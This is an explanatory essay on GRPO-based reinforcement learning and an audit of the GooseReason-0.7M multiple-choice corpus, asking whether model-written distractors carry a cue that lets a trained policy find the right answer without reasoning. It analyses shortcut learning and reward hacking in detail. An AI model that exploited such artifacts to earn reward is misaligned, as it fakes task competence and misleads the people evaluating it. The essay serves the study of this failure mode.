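# Detecting a signal in reinforcement learning data versus showing that a trained policy uses it

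## Training with verifiable rewards and artifacts in the training data

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes a language model using a program that checks each answer and assigns a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over outputs given an input, and training shifts that distribution towards outputs that receive higher rewards. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) credits RLVR with much of the recent progress of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. The method works where answers are easy to check, which in practice has mostly meant mathematics problems with a short final answer and programming problems with tests.

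The checking program scores only the answer, not how the policy arrived at it. If the correct answers in a training set share a feature unrelated to the task, a policy could in principle earn the reward by learning to use that feature. Finding the feature in the data does not show that the policy relies on it.

### One update, step by step

Many RLVR experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO builds on Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm that trains a second network (a critic) to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and instead samples several answers to the same question from the policy, then compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

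Take a multiple-choice item whose correct option is C. The policy answers it eight times, and because each answer is a fresh random sample, the eight differ. A program extracts the letter from each and compares it with C. Say three answers chose C and five chose something else. The rewards are then three ones and five zeros, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. Each answer *i* receives an advantage,

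$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ the group mean, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero (*F-GRPO* (2026) gives the formula in this form). The three correct answers get about +1.29 each and the five wrong ones about −0.77 each. The eight numbers sum to zero, a general property for which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a theorem. The update then makes the answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less so.

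Two mechanisms discourage large changes to the policy during training. For each token (word or piece of a word) in an answer, the objective described in *Range-GRPO* (2026) multiplies the answer's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Clipping that ratio limits how much one update can gain by changing the token's probability. A separate penalty discourages drift away from a fixed reference model.

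Now suppose all eight answers chose C. The mean is 1, each reward minus the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. Eight wrong answers lead to the same place, since 0 minus 0 is also 0. The reward pushes the policy nowhere in either case. (The drift penalty can still act, but it carries no information about which option was right.)

So GRPO learns only from items that the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If the eight draws are independent, a policy with a 25% chance of picking the right letter produces a mixed group about 90% of the time, but at 95% accuracy this falls to about 34%. Items therefore contribute to training less often as the policy masters them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how the share of prompts with uniformly perfect scores grows as the policy improves. *NGRPO* (2025) explains that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards uniform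 groups before the update.

Other variants change the scaling. Dr.GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and the recipe Lu and colleagues used standardizes over a batch of items instead of one group. Both still subtract the group mean, which produces the zeros.

This calculation does not depend on how the model chose the letter. Suppose it chooses C in one response by working through the chemistry, and in another because the option's phrasing stands out. Both responses get +1.29, and the update makes both more probable.

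### Artifacts, cues and faulty verifiers

An artifact is a regularity in the training data that predicts the rewarded answer but isn't part of the intended task. A cue is the feature of a single example that reflects the artifact. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The artifact is this pattern across the training set, and the cue is the object's position in a single picture. The network was meant to classify by shape but used position instead, and its accuracy fell to chance on new pictures that broke the pattern.

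Artifacts can arise without anyone planting them. Cows mostly stand on grass, so most photographs of cows contain grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers that fail on a cow at the beach. They distinguish the opportunities for shortcuts in a dataset from the decision rule a network learns. Their example with stars and moons illustrates the difference. The fully connected network in that example used position as a shortcut, but they remark in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have done so, because it responds to a shape in much the same way wherever it appears. Trained on the same pictures, it would have encountered an equally strong artifact without relying on it.

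Data artifacts and faulty verifiers are easy to confuse because both can let a policy earn reward without doing the task. A faulty verifier rewards an incorrect answer, which is a verifier false positive. For example, if the tests for a programming problem cover only three inputs, a program that hard-codes the three outputs will pass. With a data artifact, the reward is correct. The policy chose C, C is the correct option, and the verifier gave a reward of 1. An engineer who searches the reward log for wrongly accepted answers can therefore find the hard-coded program but not the artifact. Fixing the verifier requires better tests, while removing the artifact requires different training items.

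Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, notes that much research already addresses unreliable verifiers, and examines the training corpus instead. Multiple-choice data suit this purpose because a program that compares two letters has very little room for error. If a policy does find an unintended route to the reward, the items are therefore the place to look for it.

### The Golden Goose pipeline

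Lu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, published *Golden Goose* in January 2026 to address a shortage of usable problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on a blend of 136,000 problems. Only about a quarter of those problems still produced both successes and failures. The rest now produced only one or the other, as described above. Much of the text that contains reasoning, such as proofs and textbook explanations, had also gone unused in RLVR because no simple program can grade it.

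The method turns such text into multiple-choice fill-in-the-gap questions. One example starts from a textbook question about adding ammonia solution to copper sulphate solution. The written answer explains that ammonia acts as a weak base and then lists the balanced reactions. GPT-5, the OpenAI model that runs the pipeline, picks an important stretch of this answer (here the reaction of ammonia with water to give ammonium and hydroxide) and replaces it with a mask. The removed text becomes the correct option, called the gold option. GPT-5 then writes the wrong options, called distractors. In one, ammonia turns into ammonium and a free electron. Another has the right reactants but the wrong ion as a product. The prompt requires at least ten distractors that are plausible, incorrect, and similar to the removed text in style and length. The policy receives the masked answer with the options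 in random order and has to name the letter of the option that fits the gap.

Lu and colleagues added no further filtering for the mathematics, code and science material, because they judged GPT-5's questions good and hard enough. They therefore relied on GPT-5 having followed its instructions to ensure that the distractors were wrong.

Lu and colleagues chose the large number of options based on an experiment. With only three options, most of the mathematics items were too easy for ProRL-1.5B-v2, which they attributed to the model eliminating flawed options instead of inferring the missing step. With nine options, over 70% of the items gave mixed results across 16 attempts. They also tried removing the options, so that the model wrote the missing text and a second model judged it. Over 83% of the mathematics items then yielded no usable signal, largely because the model kept solving the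 whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap.

GooseReason-0.7M is the corpus that came out of this, and it draws on three sources:

- The mathematics comes from AoPS-Instruct, a set of some 650,000 question-and-answer pairs that Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, extracted from the Art of Problem Solving forum. Many are olympiad problems, and many of the solutions are complete proofs, which an answer checker cannot handle.
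- For code, Lu and colleagues used *rStar-Coder* (2025), a collection of programming problems that grew out of about 37,700 expert-written ones from competition sites. Its makers synthesized some 1.57 million new problems but obtained working test cases for only about 380,000. The pipeline uses a portion of the release that has solutions and no tests.
- The science items go back to about 650,000 pairs that Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, took from roughly 12,000 university textbooks. "Science" is a loose label here, since by their own count about two thirds of the pairs are mathematics.

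NVIDIA's model card for *GooseReason-4B-Instruct*, a model trained on the corpus, lists 235,836 mathematics items, 281,793 code items and 155,496 science items. The total, 673,125, is slightly below the figure in the corpus's name.

### What training on it achieved

Lu and colleagues first trained the saturated 1.5-billion-parameter model for another 1,100 GPU-hours. With GooseReason-0.7M added to the training data, the model gained 2.71 percentage points in mathematics, 2.12 in coding and 3.48 in science. With more training on the old data alone, it gained 0.63, 0.95 and 0.13 points, respectively.

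They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a stronger open model, on the old data (the ProRL blend) until it stopped improving, and continued training it in two ways. The figures below are average accuracies in per cent. GPQA Diamond is a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mathematics | Coding | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.21 | 42.63 | 60.26 |
| 333 steps on ProRL data | 71.65 | 53.46 | 64.39 |
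| then 156 more steps on ProRL data | 70.36 | 53.89 | 62.87 |
| or 270 more steps with GooseReason-0.7M added | 73.83 | 55.70 | 66.79 |

The last two rows differ in training length as well as data, so the table alone is not a clean comparison. In a fairer test, Lu and colleagues started from the untrained Qwen model and ran 200 steps with and without GooseReason. The mixture with GooseReason did better at equal numbers of steps. The gains look real, but they come from a mixture. According to the model card, GooseReason supplied 45% of the training data for the final 4-billion-parameter model, and the ProRL blend supplied the other 55%.

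### How correctness and provenance could become tied

Xin observes that in Golden Goose, the correct option in each item comes from the source document, while GPT-5 wrote all the distractors. Correctness therefore coincides by construction with provenance (where a text came from, and in particular whether a person or a model wrote it), which is supposed to be irrelevant to the task. If GPT-5's writing has any statistical pattern that the source lacks, that pattern marks the wrong answers, and a policy that picked up on it could find the right letter without reasoning about the question. Xin suggests looking for such patterns in rare words, sentence rhythm and syntax.

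Two of the pipeline's safeguards address problems other than provenance. Random ordering prevents an option's position from revealing the answer, and a large set of distractors makes elimination harder. The prompt's request for similar style and length does bear on provenance, but the model may not follow it. Xin points out that Lu and colleagues evaluated the accuracy of the trained models without examining the statistical make-up of the distractors. The dataset also has no labels for who wrote each option. The card for *GooseReason-0.7M* lists three fields per record: the question, the options and the correct letter. An auditor therefore has to infer provenance from the answer key by assuming that a human wrote the correct option, an assumption that the history of the source texts puts in some doubt.

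The benchmark results don't rule out that the policy learned to spot GPT-5's distractors. Lu and colleagues tested mainly on benchmarks that are not multiple-choice, where this habit can't help, so the improvement there must have come from something else. But a policy can learn both some mathematics and a bad habit in the same training run, and a benchmark without options would detect only the mathematics. Xin similarly argues that a dataset can raise accuracy elsewhere and still have a flaw in its construction.

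Xin audited GooseReason-0.7M, first with a classifier and then with a training experiment, to examine two separate questions: whether the options contain a cue to where they came from and, if so, whether a policy trained on them uses that cue.

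## Detection: what a classifier's success or failure shows

Detecting an artifact means showing that some classifier can predict the label from the cue better than chance. In a multiple-choice corpus, the label records whether an option is the gold option or a distractor. The outcome depends on which features of the options the classifier receives, what kind of classifier it is, and which options are in the sample. Suppose gold options tend to be longer than distractors. A classifier that receives only the share of rare words in each option will probably miss this. If instead gold options are medium in length and distractors are either very short or very long, a classifier that can draw only one dividing line will miss the pattern even when it receives the lengths. A sample of forty options may also be too small to reveal a pattern that would show up in forty thousand.

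A classifier's success is easier to interpret than its failure. If the test was sound, beating chance on options outside the training set shows that the data contain a regularity. A classifier that stays at chance rules out only the regularities it was capable of finding.

The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly drawn gold option higher than a randomly drawn distractor, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Plain accuracy would mislead because distractors far outnumber gold options. In a corpus of ten-option items, a classifier that labelled every option a distractor would be right 90% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

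### Five surface features and 315,499 options

Xin took the features for the first stage of the audit from the toolkit for detecting machine-generated text, and chose ones that require no grasp of an option's meaning. Each option becomes five numbers:

- The rare-token rate is the share of tokens below a threshold on the Zipf scale, a logarithmic scale of how common words are.
- Word-length burstiness is the variance of the word lengths divided by their mean. The words in "a weak base generates hydroxide" have 1, 4, 4, 9 and 9 letters, which gives a variance of 9.84, a mean of 5.4 and a burstiness of about 1.8.
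- Sentence-length burstiness is the same ratio for sentences.
- Character entropy measures how evenly an option's text spreads over different characters. A string of one repeated letter has an entropy of zero.
- The last feature is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the option's mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech departs from a fixed reference mix.

Some of these suit code badly, since a line of C has no sentences and hardly any parts of speech. Overall length, an obvious candidate for a cue in multiple-choice items, is not among the five. (It may leak in a little, because the entropy of short strings tends to rise with their length.)

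Xin trained two classifiers on these numbers. Logistic regression forms one weighted sum of the five features and applies the same weights to every option. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which splits the data at thresholds, so they can fit a separate rule to each small region of the feature space. Both were scored by AUROC on held-out options:

| Domain | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Options |
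|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.562 | 0.551 | 315,499 |
| Mathematics | 0.584 | 0.598 | 101,926 |
| Science (STEM) | 0.583 | 0.569 | 102,414 |
| Code | 0.416 | 0.503 | 111,159 |

Xin fairly describes the overall AUROC as barely above chance, but a difference of that size is very unlikely to be a fluke. If a quarter of the options formed the test set and one in nine was gold, the standard error would be roughly 0.003 (treating the options as independent, which they aren't quite).

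In this corpus, the gold options all come from the original sources and GPT-5 wrote all the distractors, so a classifier that learns to separate them could be detecting either correctness or provenance. Xin argues that because no feature involves content, any classifier that beats chance has found a genuine sign of authenticity, but a feature can track correctness without involving content. Suppose GPT-5 often makes a step wrong by dropping a technical condition. Its distractors would then contain fewer rare words, but so might those of a human examiner who did the same. Telling the two explanations apart would require correct options written by GPT-5 or wrong ones from the original sources, and the corpus has neither.

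### Why the trees fell below chance on code

An AUROC of 0.416 means that the trees usually ranked a distractor above a gold option. To find out why, Xin read ten code items. In all ten, the distractor was the gold code with one token changed, such as a `<` flipped to `>` or a loop bound moved by one. If the ten were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the code items are like this.

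Lu and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with an item whose gold option allocates memory for one row of an array with `data[r]=(int*)malloc(sizeof(**data)*5);`. One distractor is the same line with one asterisk missing, and all five surface features are nearly the same for both lines. Another distractor, `data[r]=malloc(5);`, differs more from the gold option, so one-token edits are probably not the full explanation, even in code.

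According to Xin, the two classes are nearly identical in surface statistics by construction, so a surface classifier has little to learn in either direction. That explains logistic regression's AUROC of 0.503, but not the trees' 0.416. On the same assumptions as before, the standard error for code is about 0.006, so a score 0.084 below 0.5 is far too low to be noise. Reversing the trees' ranking would raise their AUROC to 0.584, as good as their result on mathematics, which should not happen if the options have no usable difference between them.

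The way the data were split could affect the classifier's result. If the split assigned options individually instead of keeping each item's options together, a code item with four options that are practically identical on all five features could have three of them in the training set and one in the test set.

If the held-out option is the gold one, its three siblings in the training set are all distractors. The trees learn that this small region of the feature space contains only distractors, so they give the held-out option a near-zero probability of being gold. If the held-out option is a distractor, its siblings are the gold option and two distractors. One in three training options in that region is gold, so the trees give the held-out distractor a probability of about 1/3. Held-out distractors outrank held-out gold options because the trees fitted their training data well.

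This effect can push AUROC far below chance. If every option has a one-in-four chance of landing in the test set, a classifier that scored options only by their siblings would have an AUROC of about 0.12. Boosted trees fit such small regions only partly, so a milder result like 0.416 is plausible. Logistic regression can't do this because it has one set of weights for the whole domain, and it stayed at chance. The mathematics row gives this explanation a little more support. With so much data, the more flexible boosted trees should at least match logistic regression, but they scored lower (0.584 against 0.598). In science, though, the trees scored higher.

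All this remains a hypothesis. Xin describes the first stage as using a "stratified 75/25 held-out split" and doesn't specify whether options or whole items were the unit. (For the later training experiment, the partition did go by item.)

Alternatively, if a single classifier served all three domains, it may have learned a rule from mathematical and scientific prose that tends to give the wrong answer on code. The 0.416 would then reflect a real regularity in the code options, which a classifier trained on code alone could use.

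Training on code only, with each item's options kept on the same side of the split, would largely settle the question. A result near 0.5 would fit Xin's account of the distractors and imply that the dip came from how the first run was set up. A result clearly above 0.5 would mean that the code options carry a surface signal. If the first split separated options from the same item, it would also have lowered the trees' scores in mathematics and science wherever those options resemble one another, and the 0.584 and 0.583 would be underestimates.

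### Who wrote the gold options

Xin calls the correct options "genuine human prose". The history of the source texts contradicts this for code and makes it doubtful for the rest.

For code, Lu and colleagues state that the part of rStar-Coder they used consists of questions and solutions from a teacher model (a model whose outputs are used to train other models). NVIDIA says the same in its card for *GooseReason-4B-Instruct*. So in 281,793 items, or 42% of the corpus, a model wrote the gold option as well as the distractors.

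The mathematics came from human posts on a forum. Mahdavi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to extract the question and its answers from each thread. They then had another open model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite every solution as a detailed step-by-step explanation, because forum users write tersely and fine-tuning on the original solutions made models worse on standard benchmarks. In the example they print, a user deals with the equation $2^{2^x} + 1 = 17y$ in three sentences, while Qwen's version has eight numbered steps and tries *x* = 0, 1 and 2 one at a time. The sample record on the card for *GooseReason-0.7M* also has numbered steps, and both of the options shown begin with the step number "6."

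The science answers combine textbook wording with model-written text. Fan and colleagues extracted questions and answers from textbooks instead of generating them, partly to minimize model-written text. But many of the extracted answers skipped steps or explained too little, so the open model DeepSeek-V3 refined the pairs using the source document. Where an answer contained no reasoning, the model added an explanation and reformatted the text. It is unclear how much of any given answer is still in the textbook author's words.

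Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to return the removed steps together with the distractors, so any small change it made while copying those steps would end up in the gold option. The prompt for their separate cybersecurity corpus, GooseReason-Cyber, allows the pipeline model to summarize a web page before masking part of the summary, so the gold option can be text the model wrote itself.

The first stage of the audit therefore mostly compared GPT-5's distractors with text that other models had written or rewritten. A low AUROC on that comparison shows little about how well the five features separate human text from model text, and the signal might be stronger in a corpus whose gold options contain unaltered human text. The policy could still learn a shortcut, because it is rewarded for choosing the gold option whoever wrote it, and stylistic differences between Qwen and GPT-5 could identify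 that option just as well as differences between human and model text.

### What an AUROC of 0.562 would be worth to a policy

A policy has to pick one option out of several, not rank random pairs of options, so a cue's value to it is how often the cue alone would lead to the right pick.

A standard model from signal detection theory converts one into the other. Assume that the cue gives each option a score, that distractors' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that gold options' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by an amount $d'$. The difference between a gold score and a distractor score then has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

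$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.562 gives $d' \approx 0.22$, a shift of less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

A policy that always picks the highest-scoring of $k$ options is right when the gold option's score $x$ exceeds all $k-1$ distractor scores. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, this happens with probability

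$$P(\text{correct}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx.$$

With four options and $d' = 0.22$, a policy that relied only on this cue would get about 31% of items right, compared with 25% for guessing. The best result in the table, an AUROC of 0.598 for logistic regression on mathematics, would raise this to about 35%. In the nine-option format that Lu and colleagues favoured, an AUROC of 0.562 gives about 15%, compared with 11% for guessing. Such a policy would therefore do slightly better than guessing but still get most items wrong.

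These figures assume that the AUROC across the whole corpus also holds within a single item, which is not guaranteed. A pooled AUROC compares the gold option of an item about ammonia with distractors from items about planetary orbits or matrix algebra, whereas the policy only compares options that answer the same question.

If the gold option always contained slightly fewer rare words than any distractor in the same item, but the number of rare words varied enormously between items, the pooled AUROC would be barely above 0.5. The variation between items would obscure the small difference within each item. Choosing the option with the fewest rare words would still identify the gold option in every item.

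The normal model can also describe a less extreme case. Suppose three quarters of the variance in the score comes from differences between items. All options in an item share that part, so it cancels when the policy compares them. The remaining variation has half the original standard deviation, which doubles the effective $d'$ to 0.44. A pooled AUROC of 0.562 would then correspond to 0.62 within items, and a cue-only policy would get about 38% of four-option items right instead of 31%. The three-quarters share is illustrative, since nobody has published the real one for GooseReason-0.7M.

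Pooling can also overstate how well a classifier picks the gold option within an item. The prompt specifies at least ten distractors, so items can have different numbers of options, and gold options make up a larger share of shorter lists. If the short lists came mostly from one kind of source text, a classifier could raise its AUROC by recognizing that kind of text, which doesn't help it choose among the options of one item.

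A more useful test would give the classifier one item at a time and count how often it scores the gold option highest. Calculating this rate doesn't require a normal model, and the result is directly comparable with a policy's accuracy.

### What partial-input baselines miss

Researchers in natural language processing have used classifiers like Xin's, called partial-input baselines, which are trained and tested on only part of each example. If such a baseline does well, the dataset can be solved to some extent without the part that was supposed to matter. Researchers have used these baselines to show that models can answer many questions about images without the image. They have also taken a baseline's failure as evidence that a dataset was sound.

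Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed why the second use is a mistake. They worked with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). A hypothesis-only baseline predicts the relation without seeing the premise.

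For their first, deliberately crude dataset, they copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis therefore appears once with every label, so a hypothesis-only baseline can't beat chance, while a model with the full input can get the label from the premise.

A premise-only baseline would catch that trick at once, so they built a second dataset that defeats both baselines. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F), and let the combination determine the label:

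| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so all three labels are equally likely given only the premise's word or only the hypothesis's word. The two words together determine the label.

Because these datasets are artificial, Feng and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the original SNLI. Their classifier reached 88.28% accuracy with the full input and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding one word to the hypothesis, the last noun of the premise, raised accuracy to 74.6%. That gain of 4.5 points is about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong, which other researchers had treated as the "hard" part of the dataset.

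In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The larger model correctly predicts contradiction, apparently because similar training examples involve children smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a human reader. That is a judgement call, since people do tend to smile at cameras and the word therefore carries a little real evidence, though using it is not the same as reading the premise.

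The multiple-choice dataset SWAG bears more directly on distractors. Its makers selected the answer options to fool a set of partial-input and heuristic classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that received the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Distractors chosen to defeat one detector can therefore remain easy for a model with more information.

Xin's classifiers receive even less information than a hypothesis-only baseline, since they get five numbers about one option and nothing about the question or the other options. The policy receives the question and all the options. A gold option in GooseReason-0.7M comes from the middle of a solution, so it might match the surrounding notation and phrasing more closely than a distractor does. Features of the option alone cannot capture such a match.

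Code may have a simpler cue of this kind, which follows from Xin's finding about how the distractors were made. Suppose the gold option is `for (i = 0; i < n; i++)` and each of the three distractors changes one token. One starts at 1, another replaces `<` with `<=`, and the last counts down instead of up. The gold option then differs from each distractor in one place, while any two distractors differ from each other in two. Picking the option that most resembles the others therefore finds the gold one without reading the problem, although the five surface features might give an AUROC of 0.5.

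The cue disappears if all the mutations fall on the same token, such as `<=`, `>` and `>=` in place of `<`, because the options are then equally far from one another. Ten inspected items are too few to establish how often each case occurs across the 281,793 items. A short program could measure this by counting the tokens on which the options differ, without training a policy or a classifier.

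## The argument from a detectable signal to an exploited one

An engineer who rewrites training items because a classifier beat chance on them is assuming that a policy would otherwise come to use the cue. That assumption needs five premises:

1. The cue predicts the reward.
2. The policy can represent the cue.
3. Following the cue earns more reward than what the policy already does.
4. Training finds the cue within its budget.
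5. No stronger feature crowds the cue out.

A classifier tests only whether the cue predicts the reward. The other premises depend on the policy and the training run, so any of them can be false while the classifier's AUROC stays the same.

### Prediction and representation

Xin's classifiers beat chance, but a cue can predict the reward without helping a policy. If distractors have fewer rare words only because GPT-5 dropped a technical condition, a policy that already checks for the condition gains nothing by also counting rare words. A cue helps only if it separates options whose content looks equally good to the policy. Habits of style could do this. If Qwen numbers its steps differently from GPT-5, the numbering separates two options even when the policy finds no error in the chemistry of either. An AUROC for the cue alone doesn't distinguish a redundant cue from a useful one.

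The classifiers were given five precomputed numbers, from which even logistic regression could pick up the cue. To represent the cue, a policy would have to work out something like the variance of the word lengths from tokens, which don't spell out their letters. In Xin's training runs, the policy also had no room to write out its working, because answers were limited to 16 tokens and the model's thinking mode was off.

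The policy doesn't need those exact five features, though. Pretraining teaches a language model to estimate how likely each next word is, and many internal quantities that track word frequency would work as well as a Zipf score. The policy can therefore probably represent some version of the cue, but how easily it can do so affects which of several competing features it ends up using.

### How much reward the cue adds

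A policy can benefit from the cue without relying on it alone. A policy that chose only by the cue would get about 31% of four-option items right, so one that already gets half of them right would do worse if it switched entirely. But training adjusts weights a little at a time rather than making a policy choose between whole strategies. The policy can keep using its knowledge of chemistry while leaning slightly towards options that resemble gold answers.

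A toy model shows what the lean is worth. Give each option $j$ a content score $s_j$, which stands for everything the policy knows about the subject, and a cue value $c_j$. The policy picks option $j$ with probability

$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{\theta c_j + s_j}}{\sum_m e^{\theta c_m + s_m}},$$

where $\theta$ is the weight on the cue. At $\theta = 0$ the policy ignores the cue entirely. With a reward of 1 for the gold option $g$ and 0 otherwise, the expected reward on an item is just $p = \pi_g$. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is

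$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta} = p\Big(c_g - \sum_j \pi_j c_j\Big) = p \sum_{j \neq g} \pi_j\,(c_g - c_j).$$

Now assume that the cue and the content scores are independent. At $\theta = 0$ the probabilities depend only on content, so the average of $c_g - c_j$ is the same number $\delta$ whatever those probabilities are. The distractors' probabilities add up to $1 - p$. Averaging over items gives

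$$\left.\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[p]}{\partial \theta}\right|_{\theta=0} = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]\;\delta.$$

This gradient is positive whenever $\delta$ is positive and the policy is unsure about at least some items, so in this model putting a little weight on the cue then always increases expected reward. The table gives the size of the gradient for $\delta = 0.22$, the shift that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.562, and for a content feature with $\delta = 1$. The table assumes that every item has the same $p$.

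| Probability of the gold option | Cue, δ = 0.22 | Content feature, δ = 1 | Cue, with GRPO's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.095 |
| 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.250 | 0.110 |
| 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

At $p = 0.25$, raising $\theta$ from 0 to 0.1 would add about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The pressure towards the cue peaks at 50% accuracy. As a policy that starts from guessing gets better at real chemistry, the cue therefore becomes more rewarding until accuracy reaches 50%, then less rewarding, with little left to gain from it by 95%.

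GRPO makes that decline less steep because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in large groups. The factor $p(1-p)$ therefore becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the cue's gradient at 95% accuracy is half its value at 25%, instead of a quarter.

Average accuracy can mislead here. A policy that is always right on one half of the items and always wrong on the other half averages 50%, but $p(1-p)$ is zero on every item, so the cue adds no reward.

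The content feature's gradient is about 4.5 times the cue's at every accuracy because their shifts are 1 and 0.22. Both weights start to grow, but the content weight grows faster. Once the policy uses the content feature, the cue improves accuracy less. Under the normal model from the previous section, a policy that makes the best use of one feature with a shift of 1 gets 55.2% of four-option items right. Adding an independent cue with a shift of 0.22 raises the combined shift to $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.22^2} \approx 1.02$ and the accuracy to 56.0%, a gain of less than one point, compared with six points for a guessing policy.

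So following the cue earns more reward, as the inference requires, but the gain may be too small to matter. A policy trained perfectly on such data would still put some weight on the cue, but removing the cue would barely change the policy's accuracy.

The toy model leaves out a good deal:

- Most RLVR policies write out their reasoning before they answer, and the update reinforces the reasoning along with the letter. Training can therefore change the content scores themselves, and a cue can influence what the policy writes on its way to an answer. The model fits best where, as in Xin's runs, the policy answers almost immediately.
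- A real network has no separate weight for the cue. A change that helps with one item alters the answers to others.
- The policy may not start at $\theta = 0$. Pretraining could leave it with a taste for certain phrasing, which the reward could then amplify.
- Cue and content may not be independent. If the policy's mistakes fall mostly on distractors that look like gold options, the average cue difference on those mistakes is smaller than $\delta$ and can even be negative, in which case training pushes $\theta$ down.

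### Finding a weak cue in a short run

The difficulty in learning to use the cue is noise, not exploration. Reinforcement learning often fails to find a high-reward behaviour because the policy never tries it, but a policy that hasn't mastered a four-option item will sample the gold option fairly often, and some of those samples will happen to agree with the cue.

Xin ran 60 GRPO steps with two answers per item, so an item produces an update only when one answer is right and the other is wrong. In the toy model, that update moves $\theta$ in proportion to the gold option's cue value minus the cue value of the wrong option the policy chose. This difference averages 0.22 but has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so on a typical item the noise is much larger than the signal.

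At an effective batch size of 8, 60 steps cover at most 480 pairs. A policy at 25% accuracy produces a mixed pair 37.5% of the time, so about 180 pairs are usable. The average difference over 180 pairs has a standard error of 0.105, which puts the cue's 0.22 only about two standard errors from zero, while a content feature with a shift of 1 would be more than nine away. Even an ideal learner would struggle to tell this cue from dozens of other features that correlate with the reward by chance in the same 180 pairs.

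The limitation is specific to this training budget, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of pairs while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. With 1,800 usable pairs, the cue would be between six and seven standard errors from zero. A run as long as those of Lu and colleagues, who trained for hundreds of steps, could well reach that many pairs. Finding no exploitation in a short run is therefore weak evidence that a long run would show none, at least for a cue this faint.

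### Competition between features

The idea that one feature can keep a network from learning another comes from supervised learning. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which every feature predicted the label but some features were simpler than others. One threshold on the simplest feature separates the two classes, while the classes alternate in five or seven bands along the complex features, so a network needs several thresholds to separate them.

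The experiments tested which features a trained network used by randomizing some features in the test data and leaving the rest unchanged. Randomizing the simple feature reduced the networks to chance. Randomizing all the banded features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each seven-band feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple feature, and scored about 95% on new data when they could have scored 100%.

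When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the training data, the same networks learned the banded features and reached 100%, so they had been capable of using them all along. For an auditor, this means that a policy may be ignoring a cue only because an easier feature is available, and removing that feature from the data could lead the policy to use the cue.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished two properties of a feature that earlier work had often conflated. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, an intended feature was right 90% of the time. A shortcut was right less often, but they could amplify it so that it accounted for more of the input's variation. When they amplified it enough, networks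 relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. This bias grew with network depth and was nearly absent in purely linear networks. An image network similarly favoured a large coloured circle over a smaller square whose colour predicted the label better.

Another test used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became a better predictor in training, accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, brought accuracy back up. The network had been using the background partly because it was easy to extract.

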